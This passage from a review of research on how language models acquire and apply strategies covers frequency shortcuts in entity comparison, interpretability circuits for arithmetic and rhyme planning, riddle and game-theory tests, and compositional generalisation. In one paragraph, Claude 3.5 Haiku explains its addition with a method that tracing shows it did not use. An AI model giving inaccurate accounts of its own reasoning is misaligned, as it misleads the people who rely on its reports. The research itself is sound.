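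A more decisive experiment would compare two rules that models find equally hard to follow. One would have a common name, such as avoiding risk, and the other would be an arbitrary rule with several steps, such as comparing two features of the options, using the result to choose a third feature, and deciding on that feature alone. Researchers would train models on choices that follow each rule until they were equally accurate on both. They would then test whether the models could state each rule and apply it in unfamiliar settings, and whether a single steering vector was enough to make them follow it. If fine-tuning only shifts a model towards concepts it already has, the models should do well with the named rule but fail to apply the arbitrary one to cases unlike those in training. If they did equally well with both, they would have constructed a new rule.

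## Heuristics, algorithms and what the network computes

When a model answers correctly, it may be using the intended method or a shortcut that gives the same answer. To find out which, a researcher can ask questions for which the candidate strategies give different answers, and check which strategy best predicts the model's choices. The researcher can also change something inside the network and see which answers change.

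### Three ways to pick the larger country

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used only model outputs to study questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The intended method is to recall the two areas, 552,000 square kilometres for France and 8.51 million for Brazil, and compare them to conclude that Brazil is larger.

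A model could also pick the name it has seen more often. In the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints, "France" occurs 211.5 million times and "Brazil" 67.3 million times, so this shortcut gives France. Or the model could pick whichever country the question names first, or last. Asking the question in both orders separates all these strategies, which no single question can do.

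| Strategy | "France and Brazil" | "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent name | France | France |
| First position | France | Brazil |
| Last position | Brazil | France |
| True value | Brazil | Brazil |

A model might still answer Brazil both times because of some quirk about Brazil, so the researchers compared a large number of pairs. At each checkpoint they fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Here it estimates the probability that the language model picks the first-named country:

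$$p=\sigma\!\left(b+w_f\log\frac{n_1}{n_2}+w_v\log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the number of times each name has occurred in training so far, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true areas. The constant $b$ represents any preference for a position, because it stays the same whichever countries fill the two places. The researchers tried many other features, including population and economic output, and found that these three gave the best fit.

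The base-10 logarithm of the France-to-Brazil ratio is about 0.50 for frequency and about −1.19 for area. If a model relies only on frequency, with $w_f = 4$ and the other terms at zero, the regression gives France a probability of 0.88. If the model relies only on area, with $w_v = 4$, that probability is less than 0.01.

To measure how much each strategy matters, Chan and colleagues removed one feature, refitted the regression and recorded how much worse it predicted the model's choices, a loss they call the feature's drop-one accuracy. If the full regression predicts 85 per cent of the choices and the version without the true-value feature (the countries' areas) predicts 67 per cent, that feature scores 18 points. Drop-one accuracy does not measure how often the model is right. It can also understate a strategy that overlaps with another. Text tends to mention large countries more often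 (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a regression without the frequency feature could still predict many choices of a model that always picked the more familiar name.

### From familiar names to true values

The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on two passes through about a billion tokens. Models this small did not learn to tell which of two countries is larger from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that name two countries and then give the larger one, in the same wording as the test questions. The share of these sentences in the training mix determined which strategies appeared during the 7,560 training steps.

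| Share of task data | More frequent name | Position | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | persists to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | the same | persists to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | the same | short phase | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | no phase | within the first 1,000 steps |

Task data did not affect the frequency phase, but the distribution of names did. In ordinary text a few names are very common and most are rare, a pattern called a Zipfian distribution. In the small models' training text, the most common country occurred about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. Chan and colleagues selected text in which the names occurred more evenly, cutting the ratio to 11. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned the true comparison sooner. Comparisons of economic output gave the same result. For people's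 birth years, however, evening out the task sentences made a clear difference, perhaps because ordinary text rarely mentions most people.

These experiments are good evidence that the training text causes the shortcut, because the researchers changed the text and retrained the models. However, making the text mention every country equally often also changed its topics, with less about American politics and more about, for example, fruit in Madagascar.

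The frequency bias shrank during training, but even late in training the models got more pairs right when the larger country was also the more familiar one. Chan and colleagues call the last phase "the correct algorithm", but they measured which influence on the answers was strongest, and frequency still had a weaker effect.

To test for memorised answers, the task sentences left out 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs. The true-value feature became about as important for those pairs as for the others, so the model had not simply stored an answer for each pair. However, this does not show that it recalls two areas and compares them. The largest country completes the phrase "the larger country is" in every task sentence where it appears, and the smallest never does. A model could therefore learn how often each country is the answer and use that to rank pairs it had never seen, without any information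 about area. It would still be comparing two stored quantities, but it would have learned them from the answers.

That explanation is less likely for OLMo-2, because its training did not depend on such added sentences. The researchers examined 26 checkpoints of each of four OLMo-2 models and found the phases in the same order, with all four models following frequency first and then position. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models did not move beyond position. The 13-billion model began to follow true values after about a trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion.

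Accuracy alone would not have shown much of this. The 7-billion-parameter model got 65 per cent of comparisons right at both the first and the last checkpoint in the study, even though it had switched from relying mainly on frequency to relying mainly on position in between.

The researchers also tested the largest model on nine kinds of comparison, including films, universities and American states, each with one version asking for the larger item and one for the smaller. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. The familiar name is usually wrong when the question asks for the smaller item, yet frequency was the best predictor in eight of those nine versions, so partial knowledge of the answers cannot explain the preference. Some comparisons skipped a phase, but the order mostly held. At the end of the first stage of pretraining,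 the model answered correctly in both orders for 78 per cent of country pairs. When asked which of two universities had more students, it still picked the first-named one in both orders for 37 per cent of pairs.

Models sometimes learn the general rule before the shortcut. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small networks on an invented language whose grammar allows exactly two million sentences. A model that knew only the grammar, and knew it perfectly, would give each sentence a probability of one in two million. A model that gives a training sentence a higher probability must have memorised something about that sentence. Early in training, the probabilities of seen and unseen sentences rose together towards one in two million. Later, in the two larger networks, the probabilities of seen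 sentences rose above that value while those of unseen sentences fell.

The two results are compatible if models learn the easiest useful regularity first, which is how Chan and colleagues explain their phases. That regularity is the grammar in the invented language and, for countries, how often a name occurs. The invented-language networks also trained for up to a million steps on a small set of sentences, which encourages memorisation far more than ordinary pretraining does.

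### Switching between familiar patterns and the rule in the prompt

A model can also switch back and forth between strategies during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of two openly documented model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, on prompts where a familiar pattern and the rule in the prompt lead to different answers. One test flips the labels on film reviews, so that "a great movie" is negative and "terrible film" is positive, then asks about "a smile on your face". The rule in the prompt gives "negative", but the association learned in pretraining gives "positive". Across eight datasets, the models often switched between the two kinds of answer from one checkpoint to another. On one set of long film reviews, the small models consistently gave the familiar label, while large ones often followed the prompt.

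The most extreme switch was on an arithmetic test. The prompt shows 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the series and 8 if it does the arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model's score fell from 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training to 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion, then rose to 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

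Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the swings. Scores on ten standard datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining, so the models' general ability was not rising and falling. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so they were not an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. A single further training step hardly changed the results, and averaging five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

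Their explanation is that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which wins. In a small experiment, they continued training the 32-billion-parameter model on text selected to favour either the series or the sum, and each selection stabilised the behaviour in the intended direction. This supports the role of data, but it is not direct evidence of competing circuits, because the experiment measured only the model's answers. The swings may also exaggerate the underlying change. All the test questions share one kind of prompt, so a moderate shift between two nearly equally likely responses could change most of the answers at once.

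Checkpoints did not switch between general "pattern" and "rule" states either. Scores on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints. The swings also affected fine-tuning tests with coded cities and unnamed functions, like those of Treutlein and colleagues, so whether a fine-tuned model can name the hidden city depends partly on the starting checkpoint.

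Wen and colleagues call a model that gives the familiar answer a parrot and one that follows the prompt intelligent. This is fair for the sums, because 4 is wrong, but less fair for the reviews. Recognising that a smile suggests a good film is also a general ability, and a model that answers "positive" may have classified the review well and ignored a strange instruction. The flipped labels show which of two learned responses the model gives, but not that only one of them is general.

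### Removing and replacing parts of a network

A strategy that predicts a model's choices may still differ from what the network computes. Researchers study the computation by intervening in it. In an ablation, they switch off one component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average over many prompts. If the answer changes, the component mattered. Ablation is less informative about what the component was doing. Setting the output to zero may also give the rest of the network a value it never normally receives.

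Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a different prompt. Suppose a model correctly completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. The researcher runs the model on "21 + 17 =", saves one layer's output, and then runs "226 − 68 =" again with the saved output substituted at that layer. If the model becomes more likely to answer 38, the layer was carrying information that helps determine the answer.

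Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, measured this effect as

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right],$$

where $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ is the answer to the other prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are probabilities before and after the patch. If the patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two fractions are 4 and 1, and the effect is 2.5.

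The components with large effects form a circuit, the part of the network that does a particular task. To check that a circuit is complete enough, researchers replace everything outside it with average activity and measure how much of the full model's performance is left. The arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B scored 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the performance with every component averaged out and 1 is the intact model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit using only sums that the model gets right, so it explains the model's successes better than its mistakes.

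### Arithmetic by many heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons, the smallest units in the feed-forward layers. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers (roughly 1.5 per cent of each layer) were enough to produce the right answers. Most responded to a simple numerical pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range somewhat more likely. Others responded when one of the numbers was even. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to a pattern of this kind.

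None of these heuristics can solve 226 − 68 alone. Suppose one neuron adds support for answers from 150 to 180 and another adds support for answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third heuristic could single out 158. The network adds up the support for each answer, and the answer with the most support is the most probable output. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the heuristics work independently and in no particular order.

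They tested the idea by ablation. When they switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the sums that fit the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. Most answers stayed correct, partly because other heuristics still supported them. Removing neurons from several of the types that fit a given sum lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from types that did not fit it.

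The model had more relevant heuristics, on average, for the sums it got wrong than for those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, the heuristics built up gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or were being replaced by a better one.

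These models are old and answered without a chain of thought. They also process a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that processes single digits might work differently. The researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people would recognise, so they could have missed a less familiar form of organisation.

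### Parallel paths and planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network whose units, called features, each often respond to one recognisable thing. They traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt, then tested these findings by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

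Tracing how the model adds 36 + 59 revealed two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not appear in the tracing.

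The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no written sum. In one citation, it helped to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer 9, but other features detected that a multiplication followed and used the 9 to reach 27.

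The same study found planning in poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in another rhyme. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

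In these poems, the model chose a goal and then found words that led to it. This is closer to the everyday meaning of a strategy than an addition feature is. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or their tools had missed it.

A general method can also work alongside a shortcut. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut to Austin operating at the same time. Balesni and colleagues found that this kind of two-step reasoning often failed in their experiments, but here the model had presumably met the facts many times in pretraining.

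Results are mixed on whether models use the same computation in different languages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features were active. When researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for another language task shared components across languages, but that the signals those components used differed between languages.

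These examples are all selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network copies the original imperfectly and does not show why the attention layers move information where they do. Some interventions needed unnaturally strong activity, in one case six times the usual level. The experiments show that these mechanisms exist in the model, but not how often it uses them.

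### From a circuit back to its training data

Researchers can also combine this work with influence scores to ask which training documents built a circuit. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this mainly for induction heads, which are parts of the attention layers that continue repeated sequences. If the text contains "A B" and later another "A", these heads make "B" more probable. Chen and colleagues used the influence formula that Ruis and colleagues had applied to worked answers, but they replaced the probability of an answer with a measure of how well the head does its job and included only the head's own parameters.

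They checked the scores by retraining four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner, while removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. This tests the effect of pretraining data directly, which was impractical for Ruis and colleagues because their models were much larger.

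The heads still ended up about equally strong with or without the influential samples. They kept developing even when the researchers blocked learning from 95 per cent of the samples during part of the period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads result from the training text as a whole and that particular samples mainly affect how quickly the heads form.

So a general mechanism can come from a great many documents without depending on any small group of them. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code, database entries and meaningless strings of repeated letters. Training on repetitive text rewards copying, even though none of these samples explains or demonstrates a method as a worksheet does. Copying a sequence is a much simpler skill than finding a slope, so the result may not carry over to skills that need several different steps.

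The method requires a circuit that researchers have already found, and they haven't found one for most strategies. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) instead traced a simplified description of when a model refuses harmful requests. On one test set, this description predicted only 67.3 per cent of the model's decisions, while always guessing the more common decision would have scored 62.6 per cent.

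### Do many heuristics amount to a strategy?

If a network solves nearly every sum in some range by combining hundreds of partial heuristics, one could say it has a strategy for arithmetic, or only a large set of shortcuts.

The best argument for "only shortcuts" comes from tampering with the network. If a system computes slopes by subtracting and dividing, a fault in the subtraction produces errors that follow one rule across all slope problems. In Llama 3 8B, switching off one type of heuristic mainly affects the arithmetic problems that fit it, and the model still gets most of those right. No single heuristic is responsible for subtraction in general. The network does add up the heuristics' support for each answer in a final stage, but it does this for every token it produces, including the names of capital cities, so that stage cannot be what makes the heuristics a method of arithmetic.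 The total is also not guaranteed to favour the right answer, and for some problems it doesn't.

School addition also looks like a collection of parts when examined closely. It relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and a person who forgot that 6 + 9 = 15 would get only some additions wrong. People call it a method because the entries combine to give the right answer for any two numbers. Chen and colleagues also point to evidence that several structurally different circuits can carry out the same abstract mechanism, so a method need not correspond to a single circuit.

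If that is right, the number of parts matters less than whether they combine in a way that works across the whole class. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku can do this for two-digit sums. If the rough path places 36 + 59 between 88 and 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. Neither path alone gives the exact sum, but together they form an exact procedure as long as the estimate is that accurate. The heuristics in Llama 3 8B include similar pieces, but they fail on some sums of the same kind and size as those they solve, so they only approximate a procedure.

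An exact method of addition is still a procedure for one kind of problem. A strategy in the wider sense also requires the model to recognise when a problem calls for addition, as in the taxi example. The journal citation is the best evidence here that a model can do this, because the text contains no instruction to add. Lindsey and colleagues showed that the addition feature affects the predicted year, but did not determine how the model recognises that it should add.

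## Changing the surface and keeping the strategy

Researchers outside a company usually cannot look inside its models, so they have to infer a model's method from its answers. They mainly do this by altering problems. They can change the wording, numbers or setting so that the same method still works, or keep the wording nearly the same and change which method the problem needs.

Suppose a model knows that if a tailor sews 5 shirts in 5 hours, 10 shirts take 10 hours. The same scaling applies to a ferry that makes 3 crossings in 2 hours and so needs 6 hours for 9. But if 5 shirts dry on a line in 5 hours, 10 shirts hung side by side also dry in 5 hours.

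| When the model scales up | Sewing | Ferry | Drying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in questions about shirts | 10 hours | no method | 10 hours, wrong |
| In any question that mentions a quantity and a time | 10 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours, wrong |
| Only if more items take more time | 10 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours |

A researcher needs both the ferry question and the drying question. With the ferry question, they can identify a model whose method works in only one setting. But a model that picks its method by the wording could pass any number of tests like that one, so they need the drying question to identify it.

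The drying question is also an old trick question, so a model may have memorized the answer. Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, known as contamination, because their questions and solutions circulate on the web.

It is hard to measure how much contamination raises a score. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave three 7-billion-parameter models questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models could reproduce the answer options verbatim for 6.5 to 7 per cent of the questions, yet their accuracy on those questions was 47.2 per cent lower than on the rest. The two groups contain different questions, so this gap does not show that contamination lowers scores. Some multiple-choice questions also share a stock set of options, which a model could repeat after a few examples without having seen the question before.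 The result does suggest that a model can recite a question without knowing its answer, so a recitation test is a poor guide to how inflated a score is.

Two early studies altered familiar tasks to try to stop models from relying on stored answers. One task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) was addition in base 9 instead of base 10. GPT-4 had scored 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), as Zimmerman and colleagues summarise it, changed problems like these and found that strong performance could drop.

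The main objection to such tests is that an altered problem can be harder than the original. People who know how to add also make more mistakes in base 9, and new numbers can make a calculation longer. On a short test, a drop of a few points may be chance. These objections are weaker if the altered problem is easier than the original.

### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made riddles easier by removing the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing left to solve. They made 30 such pairs, changing only a few words in each.

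They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model scored the responses, and a human coder who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with its scores. In a separate experiment, 100 adults each answered three genuine and three altered riddles. The table shows five of the nine models. The last column gives the share of genuine riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40 per cent of the text.

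| | Genuine riddles, % correct | Altered riddles, % correct | Riddles recited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals, while people did better. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 per cent came from answering as if the trick were still there. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if the models often recalled the familiar answer.

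Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It could reproduce as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it looked for a trick in only about 3 per cent of its answers to altered riddles, compared with about 78 per cent for Opus. A model can therefore memorise a riddle and still detect that the problem has changed. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models have not achieved flexible reasoning, which fits most of the models they tested but not Gemini.

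None of the models ran in thinking mode, where they write a long chain of thought before answering, so the study does not show how well they do when they can check their first idea. The comparison with people is also uneven. Participants saw genuine and altered riddles in the same session, which may have alerted them that some had no trick, while the models saw each riddle separately. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but kept answers from models that could recite it. This makes people look worse on the genuine riddles, but does not affect the results on the altered ones.

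A model may answer that the horse is called Sunday because it retrieved the answer to the original riddle, or because it has a general strategy of looking for a trick in anything that sounds like a riddle. The second would be strategy-level knowledge, badly applied. For some riddles, no model could recite the original, so errors on the altered versions would be better evidence of the general strategy.

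### Rules for invented languages

The riddles test whether a model stops using a familiar method when it no longer fits. Zimmerman and colleagues used their invented languages to test whether models can follow an unfamiliar method. They described the languages, without example outputs, to five model set-ups: GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with and without thinking mode, OLMo-2, and a Llama 3 model without instruction training. Each set-up produced 50 outputs per rule.

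One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. With a control prompt, models saw a list of the pairs but had to write an ordinary English story. With another prompt, they had to write a story in a new language built from the same pairs. If models only repeat what is in the prompt, both prompts should produce similar numbers of rare pairs. GPT-4o's median share of rare pairs was 0.2 per cent in the English stories and 56.6 per cent in the invented language. Llama's outputs for the two prompts did not differ reliably.

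In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When also instructed to make the added verb unrelated in meaning, all five models chose verbs less similar to the originals, although related words normally occur together.

The results on the translation tasks are the hardest to attribute to familiar wording. In one task, both languages mark tense with the same three endings, but the endings have different meanings in each language.

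| | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | -qw | -jx | -kz |
| Second language | -jx | -kz | -qw |

A model that copies -qw from a past-tense verb turns that verb into a future-tense one. The full task combined about 15 such rules. A harder version had about 17 and used mostly numbers and punctuation, so the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen in thinking mode occasionally produced a perfect translation. On the harder version, its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

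The perfect translations are the best evidence. Much of the analysis shows only that outputs were closer to the answer than random strings were, which a model could achieve by copying parts of the prompt. Contamination is unlikely to explain the successes, because a search of eight training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers found only one, in unrelated contexts.

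The results count against the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. They are less informative about strategies learned in training, because the prompt states every rule. The models had to understand and combine the rules, but did not have to choose a method.

### Thinking ahead about an opponent

A player's move in a game can show how far ahead the player has thought, but models have read a great deal about the standard games and may be repeating what they read. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) describes two other 2026 studies in which this mattered. In one, models did much worse on games with randomly generated payoffs than on well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the usual strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs so that it was no longer right.

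Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. They used level-k theory, which classifies players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player ignores the opponent. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on.

In one of their games, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70. A player receives the number chosen, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's number, or plus 8 if it is exactly 1 below. A level-0 player picks the largest number, 70. Against 70, choosing 68 gives 68 + 24 = 92, while 69 gives 77 and 70 gives 70, so a level-1 player chooses 68. A level-2 player expects 68 and chooses 66, which gives 90. A level-$k$ player chooses $70-2k$, up to level 10, so a player who chooses 60 is reasoning at level 5.

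Many games do not separate the levels like this. Suppose two players must divide 10 coins and a level-0 player demands 7. A level-1 player's best response is to demand the other 3, and a level-2 player's best response to 3 is to demand 7 again. A demand of 7 could then come from a level-0 or a level-2 player.

A model could still take a shortcut in the first game by working out one step and then repeatedly subtracting 2. To detect this, Zhang and Sarkar designed a game for five players in a ring, who choose numbers from 1 to 20. Each player gets a bonus of 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and a bonus of 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour. The best choices start with 20, 17, 14 and 11. If both neighbours choose 11, then 8 yields 18 (8 + 10), 18 yields 21 (18 + 3), and 20 yields 20. The next best choice is therefore 18, but a model that keeps subtracting 3 would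 choose 8.

The researchers tested four models against opponents from level 0 to level 9 in two games, an auction and a game in which players demand shares of a prize. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past moves.

| Per cent of moves scored correct | 50-to-70 game, level described | 50-to-70 game, past moves | Ring, level described | Ring, past moves | Demand game, past moves |
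|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 41.1 | 61.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 90.5 | 86.0 | 64.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 90.0 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 55.0 | 0.5 |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models did well in the ring game, so they could not have been relying on simple subtraction. This is good evidence that they can carry out a many-step procedure in a new setting. The experimental studies that Zhang and Sarkar cite had looked for at most about four levels in people. But for opponents at level 4 and above, the models read in the prompt that each level responds to the one below, so they already have the method and only have to apply it.

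The scores based on past moves are harder to interpret, because a model can respond to the moves it sees without working through the levels. Those moves also vary at random, and the study scores the response to the opponent's intended move, even when a different response would earn more. In the demand game, the players share a prize of 20. If their demands total more than 20, the player with the lower demand gets 80 per cent of it and the other gets nothing. Under the sampling formula, a level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41 per cent of the time, 18 about 24 per cent and lower amounts otherwise. The study counts 18 as correct because it is the best response to 19, the intended move. Against the actual mix, however, 18 earns about 5.9 on average and 15 earns about 10.5, so a model that responded sensibly to the moves it saw would be marked wrong.

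The same thing happened in the 50-to-70 game against a level-9 opponent. The expected answer was 50, but the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default. By the same calculation, choosing 50 earns about 68 on average, so 70 was the better choice. The low scores in this condition are therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning.

### How to read a pass or a failure

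If a model still passes after a researcher changes a problem's wording or numbers, its method does not depend on what the researcher changed. It may still depend on something else, or the model may have several narrow methods that together cover all the test questions. If the model also passes when the wording stays the same but the problem requires a different method, it must be responding to some feature that separates the two problems. That feature could be the one that determines which method is correct, or another that happens to coincide with it in the test. Such a coincidence is less likely when the test is more varied.

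A model can fail a problem and still have the strategy, because it may have misread the task. In the level-k games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was usually one level short. Zhang and Sarkar found that it calculated each step correctly but took the wrong number of steps. When the prompt describes a level-5 opponent, the right move is that of a level-6 player, but Sonnet may have worked out the opponent's move and stopped there. If moves within one level are also counted as correct, its score in the ring game rises from 41.1 to 97.8 per cent.

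Slips in arithmetic have a similar effect. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 10-step calculation without error about 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step calculation only about 37 per cent of the time. Its accuracy falls even though it uses the same method. Researchers can detect this by scoring each step separately, as Zhang and Sarkar did.

Answer length can also affect the score, because the scorer may count an answer as wrong if the model reaches its token limit before finishing. Fascendini and colleagues had to turn off thinking mode for Qwen3.5 because its responses kept running out of time. A fair test gives the model enough room to finish and reports unfinished answers separately.

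### Combining strategies and finding new ones

Applying a known strategy to new cases is the least demanding kind of generalisation. Combining strategies means using known methods together in a way not found in the training examples. Finding a new strategy means solving a problem on which known methods, even combined, fail or take far too long.

*OMEGA* (2025) is a mathematics benchmark built around this distinction. Its exploratory problems extend a known method, for example from counting rectangles in an octagon to counting them in a twelve-sided figure. Its compositional problems combine skills that the model learned separately, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials and then finding its roots. For $x^2-3x+2$ and $x^2-5x+6$, the common divisor is $x-2$, so the root is 2. Its transformative problems need an unconventional approach. For example, instead of adding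 up the matches in each round of a 100-player knockout tournament, one can notice that each match eliminates one player and 99 players must be eliminated, so there are 99 matches.

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the exploratory problems in *OMEGA*, but helped much less with the compositional problems and hardly at all with the transformative ones. This suggests that a model can learn to apply a method more widely without learning to find other methods. However, nobody can be sure that an approach is new to a model trained on much of the web, since some, like the tournament argument, are well-known puzzles.

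Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on random symbols. They also gave pattern matching an exact definition. Suppose a network sees three-symbol inputs with these outputs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| A B E | 7 |
| C D E | 7 |
| A B F | 3 |

"A B" and "C D" gave the same output when followed by E. If the network treats them as interchangeable, it can predict that "C D F" gives 3. Chang and colleagues call such fragments functionally equivalent and define pattern matching as generalising by swapping them. A training set's coverage is every input reachable from its examples through such swaps. This kind of pattern matching offers no basis for predictions outside that coverage.

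In the main task, a random table turned the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate symbol, and another random table combined that with the third symbol to give the output. With 50 possible symbols, guessing is right 2 per cent of the time. The networks stayed at that level on problems outside the coverage, however long they trained. They learned problems inside it sooner when two fragments had given the same output in more contexts. With 5,000 training examples, a learner that relied on a single shared context could in principle have solved every test problem made from familiar parts, but the networks needed about 20,000.

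The researchers also proved how the amount of training data must grow. If there are $n$ symbols and the learner needs $k$ shared contexts before it treats two fragments as equivalent, the number of examples required grows roughly as

$$N \propto n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}.$$

For $k=2$ the exponent is 2.25, and the networks' measured exponent was 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. Increasing the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did little to make up for missing examples.

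In a much harder task, the second symbol affected both the intermediate result and the final step, so "A B" and "C D" were no longer interchangeable even if they led to the same intermediate result. The networks formed a separate internal representation of that result for each value of the second symbol. One reached 96 per cent accuracy, but only after 36,000 passes through nearly all the possible combinations. Writing out the intermediate result reduced the amount of data the networks needed but did not eliminate the problem.

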